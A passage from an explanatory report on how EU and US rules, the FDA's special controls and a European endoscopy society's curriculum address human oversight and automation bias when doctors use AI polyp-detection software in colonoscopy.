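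The rule does not yet apply to medical devices. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. That is a year later than the original law provided. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the delay comes from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements could change again before they apply, because the Commission has proposed making the medical-device rules the main framework for such products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

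Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect a choice between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that someone has told the doctor about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, researchers would count how many of the system's errors people noticed while overseeing it for a set time. For colonoscopy, that could be the video test described above. Langer and colleagues consider experiments more informative but expensive, and suggest using them where a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The EU is stricter with baggage screeners. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners must have extra training if their scores on projected threats fall below a set level.

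In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software under 21 CFR 876.1520, a rule it created when it authorised GI Genius in April 2021. The rule's special controls, listed in the Federal Register (2023), require manufacturers to test the algorithm on its own, test the product in clinical use, measure any delay to the video and show that the intended users can operate it safely and correctly.

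The FDA recognises that users who rely too much on the software may miss lesions. To reduce this risk, it requires a usability assessment and labelling that includes "warnings to avoid overreliance on the device". Tests of the algorithm measure how many lesions it leaves unmarked, and clinical tests measure, among other things, how well the product detects lesions in use. A manufacturer can meet both testing requirements without reporting how many of the unmarked lesions doctors found. Judging by the Warwick experiments, warnings may not help much with unmarked lesions.

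The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy comes closest to asking for measurement, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026). All six statements in the curriculum are based on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies to grade. One is that doctors should know about automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore software after seeing it make a mistake. Another is that training should teach doctors not to rely exclusively on AI. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested training meant to improve how doctors interact with AI.

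The last statement, which 92% of voters supported, is that hospitals should monitor relevant quality indicators before, during and after introducing AI. Mori and colleagues add that hospitals might need a period without AI to see its effect on doctors' own ability, and could consider withdrawing the software if it has unwanted consequences. The society stresses that its position statements are not binding.

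They give the ADR as an example of an indicator. A hospital that tracked it through a period without AI could notice a fall in unaided detection as large as the one in Poland, if it did enough colonoscopies. But it could not tell from the ADR whether doctors were missing more unmarked lesions while the AI was on.
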